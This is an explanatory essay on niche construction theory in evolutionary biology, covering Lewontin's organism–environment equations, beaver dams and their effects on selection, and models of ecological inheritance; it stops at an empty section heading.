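# Niche construction theory and the evolution of world-altering organisms

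## What niche construction means

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and thereby change the natural selection that acts on them, their descendants or other species. Earthworms do it when they turn over soil, trees when they shade the ground, and people when they farm. Biologists have known for well over a century that living things alter the places they live in. Niche construction theory, a body of models and claims developed since the 1980s, treats this alteration as an evolutionary process in its own right. Many biologists dispute that it is one.

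### Selection and the evolutionary niche

Natural selection requires individuals to differ in ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must tend to inherit those differences. Suppose some beetles in a wood are green and others brown, and birds catch more of the brown ones. If beetles tend to inherit their parents' colour, later generations will contain more green beetles, although no beetle has changed colour. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) contrasts this with Lamarck's older theory, in which the giraffe species grew longer necks because each giraffe stretched its own.

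An organism's fitness is its capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment. An allele is a version of a gene, and its frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If a thousand beetles carry two copies each, and 500 of those 2,000 copies are the "green" allele, its frequency is 0.25. Selection changes that frequency. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it benefits its bearers, as green colour does by hiding a beetle.

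The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry explains that the differences that matter to natural selection must lie in the organisms. A plant that leaves more seed only because it happened to land on richer soil is not fitter than its neighbours. The distinction between differences in organisms and differences in their surroundings is easy to draw if the soil was already rich, but much harder if the plant enriched it.

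A selection pressure is any feature of a population's circumstances that makes some variants leave more descendants than others. Niche construction theory concerns the evolutionary niche, which is the sum of all the natural selection pressures that a population faces. Ecologists usually use "niche" to mean the conditions under which a population can grow. In *Defining the niche for niche construction*, Trappes (2021) found considerable overlap between the two when ecologists define their niche narrowly, as the one a population actually occupies. The two still differ in some cases, such as habitat destruction and resources too plentiful to limit a population. A burrow, for instance, might leave the number of burrowers unchanged but still change which claw shape does best.

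### From Darwin's worms to Lewontin's equations

Charles Darwin's last book, published in 1881, was about earthworms. Worms drag dead leaves underground, mix them with mineral soil and leave casts on which microbes grow, so each generation lives in soil its ancestors have altered. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this helps the worms because their physiology is close to an aquatic animal's and they dry out easily, and the loosened, mucus-coated soil around them stays moist enough to live in. On this reading, worms have changed the soil to suit their bodies at least as much as their bodies have adapted to the soil.

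Other biologists occasionally took up the idea. Conrad Waddington, a developmental biologist, argued in 1959 that animals choose their habitat from a much wider range of conditions and so help determine the selection that acts on them. But Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, made it a general argument in the early 1980s. His essay on the organism as subject and object first appeared in 1983, and he later reprinted it in a book he wrote with Richard Levins.

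Lewontin criticized the way biologists often described adaptation, in which the environment sets a problem and the organism evolves a solution, like a key cut to fit a lock. This description requires the problem to exist before the organism. But ecologists describe a bird's niche by listing what the bird eats, where it nests and how it forages, all of which are the bird's own activities. Lewontin asked how such a niche could exist before the species did. The horse's hoof illustrates his point. The hard ground of the steppe does not explain hooves by itself, because rabbits, snakes and grasshoppers cross the same ground without them, whereas hooves suit an animal of a certain size that runs on four legs.

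Levins and Lewontin admit that convergence is awkward for this argument. Unrelated lineages sometimes evolve much the same form, as the marsupial "wolves" and "moles" of Australia resemble placental ones, which is what one would expect if the niches already existed. They reply that Australia has produced no marsupial whales or bats, so niches do not inevitably fill. That is a fair point, but it does not explain the resemblances, and they concede that convergence then needs some other explanation.

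The essay also uses "construct" for several different things. Stones are part of a thrush's environment, because thrushes break snails on them, but not of a woodpecker's. Here the bird's way of life determines what matters to it, without changing the stones. White pines in New England, by contrast, physically change their environment, to their own disadvantage. Their shade is so dense that their own seedlings cannot grow in it, and hardwoods take their place. Lewontin's conclusion that organisms construct every aspect of their environment is plausible only if both senses count.

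He put the difference between the old picture and his own into two pairs of equations. Let O stand for the state of the organism and E for the state of the environment, and let d/dt mean "rate of change over time". In the picture that he rejected,

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

How the organism evolves depends on the organism as it now is and on its environment. The environment changes according to laws of its own, through weather or geology, and O does not appear in its equation. Lewontin's replacement alters one term:

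dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E).

Now the organism appears in both equations, and neither can be solved without the other. The environment is no longer simply the cause and the organism the effect. Lewontin's example was the sea lion, which descends from a land carnivore. At first, water was a marginal habitat for its ancestors and exerted only weak selection on them. A slight adaptation to water made it a larger part of their lives, which strengthened selection on the shape of their limbs. The resulting changes made their lives more aquatic still.

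The functions f and g are placeholders, so the equations predict nothing until someone fills them in. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, show one way of doing it. Biologists have long pictured selection as a population climbing a landscape in which height stands for fitness. If organisms alter their environment, the ground moves as they climb, and Lewontin compared the result to walking on a trampoline. Tanaka and his co-authors replace the one shifting landscape with two fixed ones. Each is a function of a trait P and an environmental variable E. Height on the first, A, is fitness. Height on the second, C, measures how strongly the organisms' activity draws the environment towards a given state. The population climbs A in the direction of P while the environment climbs C in the direction of E:

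dP/dt = μ × ∂A/∂P and dE/dt = λ × ∂C/∂E.

The symbols ∂A/∂P and ∂C/∂E are the slopes in those two directions, and μ and λ set the speeds.

In one of their examples P is the type of a pathogen's antigen, the part that the immune system recognises, and E is the type that the host population's immune memory recognises best. The pathogen's fitness is

A = w(1 − exp(−(P − E)²/σ²)),

where w is the fitness of a strain that the hosts have never met and σ sets how far immunity to one strain protects against similar ones. A is lowest where P equals E, so selection pushes the pathogen away from whatever the hosts remember. The second landscape,

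C = v × exp(−(P − E)²/ρ²),

is highest where P equals E, so immune memory follows the pathogen; v is the benefit to the host and ρ plays the part of σ on the host's side. The pathogen changes, its infections change the hosts' memory, and the new memory selects for further change. The pathogen keeps climbing and never reaches a summit, because its own success moves the summit away.

Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, argue that Lewontin's first pair of equations is a misleading picture of what biologists believed. They cite Darwin's book on worms, which shows that the founder of the standard theory clearly knew that organisms shape the environment that selects among them. They seem right about that. Their more serious objection is that the second pair looks symmetrical, but only its first equation involves natural selection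 on the organism. Selection tends to improve the fit of organism to environment, but nothing in g(O, E) guarantees that a changed environment will suit the organism better, as the white pines illustrate.

### From an argument to a theory

According to *The history of niche construction research*, an account by the theory's proponents, most biologists read Lewontin's articles as an attack on adaptationism and could not see how to turn them into research. Adaptationism is the habit of explaining every trait as natural selection's solution to some problem. John Odling-Smee, an Oxford biologist, coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. He was also the first to argue explicitly that it is an evolutionary process, and he introduced the idea of ecological inheritance, the altered environment that earlier generations pass on to later ones.

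Odling-Smee then worked with Kevin Laland (who now uses the surname Lala) and the population geneticist Marcus Feldman. In a short article, *Niche Construction* (1996), the three argued that population biologists had modelled how an altered environment feeds back on the genes behind the alteration, but had not explored the feedback on other genes. In their hypothetical example, one gene in earthworms affects how they process soil, and another affects their skin or how much mucus they secrete. Many generations of soil-processing could then change the selection on the second gene. Soil-processing is now usually called the constructing trait, the one that alters the environment, and skin or mucus secretion is called a recipient trait, one whose fitness depends on the altered environment.

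Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) brought the programme to a wide readership with a book, also called *Niche Construction*. It opens with the claim that organisms play two roles in evolution, carrying genes and modifying the selection pressures that they and other organisms face.

This work produced a deliberately broad definition. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, distinguish two forms. In perturbational niche construction, organisms physically change their surroundings by digging, building, shading or excreting. In relocational niche construction, they move and so expose themselves to new conditions. The sea lion is mostly an example of the second form, since its ancestors spent more time in the sea rather than changing it. "Construction" does not imply improvement, since an organism that fouls its own habitat is also constructing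 its niche.

### Ecosystem engineers and extended phenotypes

Ecologists developed a similar idea independently. In 1994 Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak introduced the term "ecosystem engineers" for organisms that create, modify or maintain habitat and so affect the resources available to other species. Autogenic engineers do this with their own bodies. Corals form reefs with their skeletons, and trees provide habitat for lichens and squirrels as they grow. Allogenic engineers transform other materials. Woodpeckers, for example, cut holes in tree trunks, and other birds later nest in the holes.

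*Related concepts*, another page by the proponents of niche construction theory, presents ecosystem engineering and niche construction as overlapping ideas. Ecosystem engineering means changing habitat, whether or not anything evolves as a result, while niche construction requires a change in selection. An animal that migrates into a colder valley is constructing its niche without engineering anything, because the move changes the selection on its fur. Digging a burrow that makes no difference to what survives or breeds is only ecosystem engineering.

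The extended phenotype is a concept closer to niche construction theory. A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits, and Richard Dawkins proposed in 1982 that it can extend beyond the body. If a gene makes beavers better at building dams, and the dams help copies of that gene spread, the dam is as much an effect of the gene as the beaver's teeth are. An extended phenotype is thus a gene's effect outside the body that selection has favoured because it helps that gene spread.

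According to Laland and colleagues, niche construction theory differs from Dawkins's extended phenotype in the feedback and inheritance it includes. The extended phenotype covers a beaver dam's feedback to the genes that produced it, while niche construction theory also covers feedback to unrelated genes, such as those that affect a beaver's social behaviour or its resistance to disease in a pond. A dam can also outlast its builders and go on altering selection after their deaths. The extended phenotype leaves out this legacy, while niche construction theory treats it as a form of inheritance.

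The remaining difference, and the most important for this report, is that an extended phenotype must have a genetic basis, and selection must act on that basis through the change it causes. Niche construction requires neither. Learned habits can alter selection, and so can by-products, which are effects on the environment that organisms did not evolve to produce. For example, snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rock and so produce soil that helps to support the desert ecosystem, though nobody supposes that they evolved to make soil.

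### Three tests, and the question they leave open

A definition this generous risks covering everything, since every breath changes the air a little. Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Under niche construction*, therefore proposed criteria for recognising cases, which Laland and colleagues later put in simpler form:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences the selection pressures on some recipient organism, which may be the modifier itself or another species.
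3. At least one recipient population evolves in response.

A case counts as niche construction if it passes the first two tests, and as evolution by niche construction only if it also passes the third. "Significantly" has no fixed threshold, so researchers have to judge whether a change is large and lasting enough to plausibly affect selection.

The third test is by far the hardest to pass. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that for many standard examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the construction fed back on the evolution of the builder or of any other species. Earthworms certainly alter soil, and damp, loosened soil very likely changes which worms do best. But the 1996 article used a hypothetical pair of genes to show how this feedback could work, rather than measuring it.

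All three tests concern whether the recipient evolved, so a case can pass them without explaining why the constructing trait exists. The trait may have spread because of its effect on the environment, or for unrelated reasons, with the alteration as a side effect.

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, a distinction he restated in replies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) defines selection of a trait as individuals with the trait having higher average fitness than those without it, whatever the cause. He illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. The round marbles all happen to be red and the square ones some other colour, so only red marbles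 reach the bottom. There is selection of redness, but the toy selects for roundness, because a marble's colour doesn't affect whether it fits through the holes.

Living things have many traits that spread only because they accompanied something selection favoured. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so any selection that spread hearts also spread the noise. This can happen when one gene has two effects and selection for the useful one spreads the other too. It can also happen when two genes sit close together on a chromosome and selection favours one of them. The other gene then spreads with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. A trait that spreads in either way can even be harmful.

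Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that when two traits always occur together, natural selection, having no mind, cannot favour one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that "selection for" describes a cause, and that scientists routinely separate causes from the things that accompany them. An experimenter could muffle the heart's noise without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which animals suffer. The answer holds up, since it doesn't require selection to have a mind, but such an experiment is hard to run on a trait that spread millions of years ago.

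Sober builds his definition of adaptation on the same idea. A trait is an adaptation *for* doing a particular thing only if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. The definition therefore applies to each of a trait's effects separately, which makes it useful here. Beavers, for example, alter their ponds with dung as well as dams. There has surely been selection for getting rid of waste, but it does not follow that there has been selection for fertilising the pond, however much the dung changes it.

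Fromhage and Houston explain that if dam-building is adaptive, a beaver that builds a dam must leave more copies of its genes, through its own offspring or its relatives', than it would have if it hadn't built one.

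## Beaver dams and their effects on selection

That comparison is hard to make with real beavers. Researchers can more easily observe what a dam does to a stream, which plants and animals live there afterwards and, in a few cases, whether those species have changed. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### From stream to pond to meadow

A beaver dam is a wall of branches, mud and stones across a stream or the outlet of a lake. Water backs up behind it and spreads over the low ground on either side. The current slows, so silt and the nutrients it carries settle to the bottom. Trees in the flooded ground die, and the beavers fell others for food and building material. *Ecological impact* (2005), a review of both living species, the Eurasian and North American beavers, ranks them among the few animals besides humans that can significantly reshape the land and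 the way water moves through it.

After beavers leave, the unrepaired dam eventually gives way and the pond drains, exposing wet, fertile silt to full sun. *An ecosystem engineer, the beaver, increases species richness at the landscape scale* (Wright, Jones and Flecker, 2002) reports that such sites in the Adirondack mountains of New York become either alder swamps or open meadows of grass and sedge. Beavers there usually occupy a pond for less than ten years, but the meadow can last for more than fifty. A wild beaver that reaches adulthood lives for roughly ten years, so the pond lasts about as long as its builder, while the meadow can outlast several generations. *Wetland landscape transformation by beavers* (Law, Willby and colleagues, 2026) reports faster turnover at Evo in southern Finland, where beavers move every three years on average and often reflood abandoned sites.

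No single pond lasts long enough for beavers to evolve in response to it. If ponds have shaped beaver evolution, it is because each generation built new ones, so beavers kept living in ponds even though the locations changed.

### Which species live there afterwards

Wright and his co-authors worked in a forest reserve of about 6,100 hectares where beavers were the only large-scale disturbance along the streams. They used aerial photographs going back to 1942 to pick six meadows and six alder swamps that beavers had made out of forest, and four stretches of forested bank with no sign of beavers in that time. They identified the plants in 120 half-square-metre plots in each of the three habitats.

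Plots in beaver-made and forested habitat both held eight or nine species on average, so beavers made no difference to the number of species at that scale. But only 17 per cent of the 125 species grew in both habitats. To estimate the effect on the whole landscape, the researchers repeatedly drew 120 plots at random, either from forest alone or from a mixture that matched the share of stream length beavers had altered, about 27 per cent. The forest samples averaged 60 species and the mixed samples 80, an increase of a third. Two of the four forest sites supplied 96 of the 120 forest plots, so anything unusual about those two sites could strongly affect the result. But the two habitats share so few species that adding a few more forest sites would probably not overturn it.

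In Finland, Law and colleagues surveyed nine wetlands that beavers had made by damming small lakes, and nine similar wetlands whose water levels beavers had not affected. They surveyed plants and water beetles by hand and detected most other groups from the DNA that animals shed into water. They found 380 species or genera in total. The beaver wetlands averaged 38 plant species each, and the others averaged 26. On average across the ten groups of organisms, 19 per cent of the species or genera in a group occurred only in the beaver wetlands and 18 per cent only in the others. Beavers add species to this landscape by flooding part of it, but some species would presumably disappear if beavers flooded all of it.

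In Finland, the same four amphibian species lived in wetlands with and without beaver dams. But in the Cascade Range of the north-western United States, scientists from Washington State University compared 49 sites and found 2.7 times as many amphibian species where there were dams, according to the news report *Beavers may help amphibians threatened by climate change* (2020). The Finnish comparison sites were already standing water, which may explain why dams added so little for animals that breed in it. *Ecosystem Engineers at Work* (2026), a study of birds at beaver ponds in Central Europe, found that bird diversity and abundance rose with pond size, which mattered more than the presence of beavers.

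These effects easily meet the first of the three criteria for niche construction, that an organism significantly modifies its environment, but they don't meet the other two. A sedge that colonises a beaver meadow, for example, has not evolved, because it was already suited to wet, sunny ground.

### Frogs in warmer water

To pass the second test, the new conditions must change which individuals do best. Disease is one way this could happen. *Ecosystem-engineered infections* (2025) compared the share of frogs and toads carrying Bd, a fungus that infects amphibians' skin, in 23 beaver wetlands and 23 wetlands without beavers. Trees shaded 21 per cent of the average beaver wetland and 43 per cent of the average wetland without beavers. All the beaver wetlands held water throughout the year, while 11 of the others dried out seasonally. Infection was less common where there was less shade and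 more common where the water was permanent, so dams appear to reduce infection in one way and increase it in another. Either change could alter selection for resistance, but infection rates alone aren't enough to tell which animals left more young.

The best evidence that a population has evolved in response to beavers comes from wood frogs. Skelly and Freidenburg (2000), in *Effects of beaver on the thermal biology of an amphibian*, compared frogs from shaded forest wetlands with frogs from sunlit wetlands that returning beavers had cleared of trees. In a common garden experiment, they raised embryos from both in the same shaded surroundings, so that any differences were more likely to be inherited. Embryos from beaver wetlands were less likely to hatch there. Larvae from beaver wetlands tolerated higher temperatures than larvae from forest wetlands.

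We would expect both results if the frogs had adapted to warmer ponds in the less than 36 years since the beavers returned. Skelly and Freidenburg sensibly say only that the populations "may have diverged". A mother from a warm pond might provision her eggs differently without any change in her genes, and a common garden would not remove that difference. The frogs plausibly pass all three tests, but we would need to raise a second generation in the same conditions to be confident.

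### Which cottonwoods beavers leave standing

Beavers also affect trees directly by choosing which ones to cut. Bailey, Schweitzer and colleagues (2004), in *Beavers as molecular geneticists*, studied this choice among cottonwoods, American poplars that line many western rivers. Fremont cottonwood makes little or no condensed tannin, a bitter compound that deters many animals from eating a plant, while narrowleaf cottonwood makes a lot. The two species interbreed, so trees on a single riverbank can contain very different amounts.

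In the field, the researchers recorded each felled tree and the four nearest trees still standing, to compare what the beavers took with what they left. They also ran a "cafeteria" experiment, offering beavers branches from trees of known genotype. Beavers took fewer branches from genotypes with more tannin in their bark, and tannin accounted for about half of the variation between genotypes. After five years of felling by beavers in the field, narrowleaf trees and the hybrids closest to them were roughly three times as abundant as before, while Fremont trees had declined.

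This is good evidence that beavers change which trees survive, but weaker evidence about why, because the high-tannin trees differ from Fremont cottonwoods in many other genes. In Sober's sense, selection *of* tannin is clear, but selection *for* it is less clear. The feeding experiment helps because it removes differences in the trees' locations, but each branch still contains its tree's other chemicals. Five years is also hardly long enough to follow cottonwoods into their next generation, so the third test remains open.

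A beaver that eats the palatable trees selects among them much as any browsing animal does, and the dam plays no part in this. The felling becomes niche construction in the fuller sense if the altered stand then changes selection on something else, for example if a riverbank full of bitter trees favours beavers that can digest tannin. Bailey and colleagues tested how beavers affect the trees but did not test for this feedback.

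Claims about longer periods are even more speculative. Western University (2020), announcing a study of fossil beavers, noted that beavers have been cutting trees for more than 20 million years, long enough that they "might have" affected the evolution of some tree species. Perhaps they did, but the length of time shows only that selection could have happened, not that it did.

### Swimming came before dams

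Animal Diversity Web, a reference site on animals, describes the beaver's large webbed hind feet, flattened tail that drives it through the water, dense underfur, and membrane that protects its eyes during swimming. Fossils suggest that beavers had mostly adapted to swimming before they began building ponds, so the ponds were probably not the main cause of these adaptations.

*The oldest semi-aquatic beaver in the world* (Calede 2022) describes a beaver from Montana that lived about 30 million years ago and weighed well under a kilogram. The evidence that it swam comes mainly from an ankle bone, which Calede compared with those of more than 300 other rodents whose way of moving was known. The method that accounts for shared ancestry classified about 73 per cent of those species correctly, and it gave the fossil an average probability of 60 per cent of being a swimmer and 34 per cent of being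 a burrower. Those odds are not overwhelming, but freshwater snails and frogs were also found at every site where the animal was. Calede argues that beavers' ancestors dug, and that limbs suited to digging were later used for swimming.

In *Evolution of woodcutting behaviour in early Pliocene beaver*, Plint, Longstaffe and colleagues (2020) studied *Dipoides*, an extinct beaver about two-thirds the size of today's. The fossils came from a peat bed on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, which is about four million years old and full of sticks with tooth marks. An animal's diet leaves a chemical trace in the carbon and nitrogen of its bones. The team measured that trace in five animals and in plants from the same peat, and estimated that *Dipoides* ate woody plants and water plants in about equal amounts, so it was cutting wood at least partly for food.

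*Dipoides* and the living beavers belong to two branches of the family that separated more than 20 million years ago. Since both cut and ate wood, Plint and colleagues infer that their common ancestor did too. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because the giant beaver of the Ice Age, a close relative of *Dipoides*, ate hardly any wood. If the common ancestor ate wood, the giant beaver's lineage must have lost the habit. Counting only these three animals, one origin and one loss make two evolutionary changes, the same number as two separate origins.

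Dam building probably evolved last. Both living beaver species build dams, and their lineages split about 7.5 million years ago, so the behaviour is likely to be at least that old. It could be older, but the common ancestor of all the swimming beavers weighed about a kilogram or less, which Plint and colleagues consider too small to build and maintain a dam. No definite fossil dam has been found. The Ellesmere peat contains a cluster of cut sticks, cobbles and silt that looks like the core of a dam, but rivers also pile up driftwood, and the title of a later study of the site, *Wood jams or beaver dams?*, includes both possibilities.

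If these dates are roughly right, beavers were swimming some 20 million years before the earliest dams we can infer from their family tree, so the ponds they built cannot explain why they began to swim.

### Whether selection favoured the dam

Plint and colleagues propose that dams began as a by-product of feeding. Beavers carried branches back to their burrows or lodges to eat, and the leftovers happened to block the stream. The deeper water hid the entrance from predators and, in winter, kept the branches that beavers store underwater for food from freezing into the ice. Beavers that maintained the blockage survived better, and this advantage grew as the northern climate cooled from about 15 million years ago. On this account, there was at first selection only for gathering food, and selection for damming began once the accidental ponds proved useful.

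This is a scenario, and Plint and colleagues present it as one. Its second half is convincing because the behaviour is so specialised. The sound of running water alone is enough to make a beaver start building. This response is hard to explain as a side effect of feeding, but it would help an animal find and plug a leak. Dam building also takes a lot of effort and continues for years, and no other living mammal does it.

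The dam's benefit to the beavers is harder to measure. Measuring it would require knowing how many young a family raises with a dam and how many the same family would have raised without one. Comparing families that build dams with families that don't would mix up the effect of the dam with the effect of the site, because beavers on deep rivers and lakes often don't need a dam. The claim that dams evolved because they benefit the beavers living behind them is therefore an inference, but a strong one, and it makes the dam a good candidate for an extended phenotype.

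There is much less evidence that ponds have reshaped other beaver traits, the claim that matters most to niche construction theory. Social behaviour and disease resistance are the usual suggestions. Ponds may well affect selection on both, but that would take the case only as far as the second test, and nobody seems to have shown that either trait evolved in response. Webbed feet and dense fur are weak evidence for the claim because they would help a beaver in any lake or river, dammed or not.

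The flat tail is a more promising case. The tail bones of Calede's fossil are round in cross-section, like those of many other extinct swimming beavers, so tails flattened after beavers began swimming. Without a fossil dam that can be dated, we can't yet tell whether this happened before or after they began building dams.

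## How a changed environment passes to later generations

Along with their genes, beaver kits inherit a dam and the plants, insects and microbes that live around the dammed stream. In *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance*, Odling-Smee and Laland (2012) count both the dam and these organisms as part of the ecological inheritance that earlier generations leave behind. How much this inheritance affects evolution depends largely on how quickly it builds up and decays.

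### Webs, cuckoos and topsoil

Organisms can alter their surroundings in every generation without passing those changes on to their offspring. The 1996 article *Niche Construction* compares its hypothetical example, earthworms, with spiders and cuckoos. Every web spider inherits the genes for spinning and makes its own web, rather than getting one from its parents. After many generations in webs, spiders might evolve further traits that suit life there. Some spiders of the genus *Cyclosa*, for instance, build dummy spiders into their webs, which distract hunting birds.

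A cuckoo chick inherits the nest its mother chose for it. Newly hatched cuckoos push the host's eggs out of the nest, a habit that would make no sense in a nest of their own species. This inheritance comes from a parent and lasts one generation. Earthworms, by contrast, live in soil turned over by many earlier worms, most of which were not their direct ancestors.

Beavers fall somewhere in between. Odling-Smee and Laland note that families often maintain a dam for decades, but where ponds are as short-lived as in the Adirondacks, a kit may inherit its parents' pond but not pass it down as far as its great-grandchildren.

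An offspring inherits its genes once, from two parents, but many individuals pass an altered environment to many others throughout their lives, and the recipients may be unrelated or even belong to another species. The amount of environmental change passed on can also vary, whereas an offspring either receives a particular allele or doesn't. Soil can deepen a little with each generation of worms and wash away after they have gone, while beds of shells on the sea floor have accumulated over geological time.

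If all the worms in a field share the same soil, the soil gives none of them an advantage over the rest. But it can change which inherited differences between worms affect survival and reproduction. Odling-Smee and Laland compare this with a breeder who selects for the same trait for many generations, except that the animals' own activity sets the selection pressure.

### A resource and two genes

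Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996), in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, turned this argument into a mathematical model with two loci (places on a chromosome where genes sit). At the constructing locus, allele E makes its carriers add to a resource, and allele e does not. (E is an allele here, not the environment as in Lewontin's equations.) At the recipient locus, allele A does well when the resource is plentiful, and allele a does well when it is scarce. In the earthworm example, E might increase burrowing, the resource might be loose topsoil, and A might make the skin better suited to that soil.

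The amount of the resource, R, runs from 0 to 1. In the 1996 model it depends only on the organisms: R is the average frequency of E over the last n generations, with each generation counting equally. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, added renewal and depletion by outside processes such as weather. The same three authors restated both models for learned behaviour in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001). If we write p for the frequency of the constructing allele, where that paper has the frequency of a learned habit, the 1999 rule is

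R(t) = λ₁R(t − 1)(1 − γp(t)) + λ₂p(t) + λ₃.

Here t counts generations, and the other symbols are constants:

- λ₁ is the share of last generation's resource that survives natural depletion. If it is 1, nothing decays.
- λ₂ is how much the constructors add when all of them carry E.
- λ₃ is how much arrives each generation regardless of what the organisms do.
- γ is how strongly the organisms use up or destroy the resource.

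The constants must keep R between 0 and 1. In the model, the organisms either add to the resource or deplete it, so λ₂ and γ are never both above zero.

Each individual has two copies of each gene, so the recipient locus has three possible genotypes, AA, Aa and aa. Each genotype has a fixed fitness, which reflects everything except the resource. The resource adds εR to the fitness of AA, ε√(R(1 − R)) to that of Aa and ε(1 − R) to that of aa. The constant ε, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the resource matters. If ε is positive and the fixed fitnesses are equal, selection favours A when R is above 0.5 and a when R is below 0.5. The fitness of Aa is always intermediate, because √(R(1 − R)) lies between R and 1 − R.

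In each generation, the organisms alter the resource R, and R determines the fitness of the recipient genotypes. The survivors mate at random and pass on their alleles, which gives new frequencies of E and A. The next generation starts with those frequencies and whatever is left of the resource.

### Why the response comes late

Suppose that a tenth of the resource decays each generation and that constructors can add at most a tenth. With no outside renewal and no destruction, the rule becomes

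R(t) = 0.9R(t − 1) + 0.1p(t).

Let a population start with no constructors and no resource, and then let p jump from 0 to 1. No real allele spreads that fast, but the jump separates the delay in the environment from the time that E takes to spread. The shortfall, 1 − R, now shrinks by a tenth every generation, so after n generations

R = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

R is 0.10 after one generation, 0.47 after six and 0.52 after seven. If selection favours A only when R is above 0.5, it starts to favour A only after seven generations, even though every individual has been altering the environment since the first.

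The A allele also becomes less common during the delay, because selection still favours a. Under weak selection, a rare A allele takes about 17 generations to fall and then return to its starting frequency. In a small population it may disappear before then. The 2001 paper describes cases in which A falls below one copy in ten million before selection begins to favour it.

How long the delay lasts depends mainly on how durable the resource is. If half of the resource decayed each generation and constructors could add at most 0.5 to R, R would pass 0.5 in the second generation. If only 1% decayed and constructors could add at most 0.01, R would take 69 generations to pass 0.5. A long delay is therefore plausible for soil, but much less so for a beaver pond that drains within ten years. The rate of decay is an input to the model, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of construction.

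### Momentum and inertia

The same delay lets the recipient trait keep evolving after selection on the constructing trait has reversed. Under the rule above, R rises whenever p is higher than R was in the last generation, even if p is falling.

Suppose E has spread to a frequency of 0.8 while R has reached only 0.4. Burrowing then becomes a disadvantage for some unrelated reason, perhaps a new predator, and p falls by 0.02 every generation. R still rises for another eleven generations. It passes 0.5 in the fourth generation after the reversal and drops back below 0.5 in the twenty-first. Selection for A therefore begins after selection for E has ended, and for 17 generations A spreads because of burrowing even though burrowing is becoming rarer.

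Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, call this effect evolutionary momentum. They also describe evolutionary inertia, in which a population at equilibrium takes unusually long, or needs unusually strong selection, to leave it. Our example shows one reason for this. If R is 1 and everyone suddenly stops constructing, R stays above 0.5 for six more generations, and selection makes the a allele still rarer in that time. By the time conditions favour the allele, there may be few copies left to spread.

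Geneticists had already found lags and momentum in models of maternal inheritance, where a mother's traits affect her offspring directly. Those effects usually last only a generation or two, while the effects of a durable resource can last much longer.

### Alleles that would otherwise disappear

In the 1996 model, niche construction can fix an otherwise harmful allele, meaning that the allele replaces all its alternatives. It can also preserve variation that selection would normally remove, or remove variation it would normally preserve. The fitness rules above are enough to show how. The table uses fixed fitnesses from the 2001 paper and holds R constant at either extreme.

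| Fixed fitness of AA, Aa, aa | Resource | Total fitness of AA, Aa, aa | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1, 0.9 | no effect | 1.1, 1, 0.9 | A replaces a |
| 1.1, 1, 0.9 | ε = 0.3, R = 0 | 1.1, 1, 1.2 | a replaces A if a starts above one third |
| 1.1, 1, 0.9 | ε = −0.3, R = 1 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | both persist |
| 0.95, 1, 0.9 | no effect | 0.95, 1, 0.9 | both persist |
| 0.95, 1, 0.9 | ε = 0.3, R = 1 | 1.25, 1, 0.9 | A replaces a |

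In the second row, a is the allele that would normally disappear. The resource has run out, which adds 0.3 to the fitness of aa and makes it the fittest genotype. Niche construction can therefore make this harmful allele take over, but only if it is already fairly common. When a is rare, nearly all its copies are in Aa individuals, which are the least fit of the three genotypes. If the allele's fixed disadvantage were much smaller, it could spread even when rare.

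These results depend heavily on the fixed fitnesses. If ε were less than 0.1, a would be lost in this example even without any of the resource. The switch at R = 0.5 depends on the fixed fitnesses just as much. With those in the second row and ε at 0.3, a can remain common only if R stays below about 0.24. The lag in R, however, follows from slow decay whatever the fitnesses are.

Laland and Sterelny offer a possible example in aphids, which carry bacteria called *Buchnera* inside their cells. Some aphids cause their host plant to put more of the amino acid cysteine into its sap. Mutations that stop the bacteria making cysteine would ordinarily be harmful, but with plenty of it in the sap, selection apparently no longer removed them, and they accumulated. This differs a little from the model, in which the resource favours the allele. Here the extra cysteine may only have made the mutations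 harmless, and they could then have spread by chance. The example still illustrates well how a constructing trait in one species can affect a recipient trait in another.

### What mixing does to the result

The two-locus model assumes that individuals mate at random and all experience the same R. A worm with the e allele therefore benefits from loose soil as much as the worms that loosened it. The resource gives E no advantage unless E occurs together with A more often than chance would predict. Random mating breaks up such associations within a few generations, and Laland and colleagues (2001) found that they rarely lasted long enough to affect the constructing trait.

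The model therefore explains what happens to other traits once E is common, but not why E became common. E might have a higher fixed fitness, for example because burrowing helps worms escape birds. The loose soil would then be a by-product, and A would still spread in response to it.

Lehmann (2007), in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations*, argues that in a well-mixed population, a variant that leaves more offspring in the next generation will spread, whatever it does to the environment of later generations. It can spread even if it eventually drives the population extinct. Its effects on the later environment start to influence whether it spreads when offspring stay near home, because the individuals who later live in the altered place are then likely to carry the same gene.

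### Traits that many genes affect

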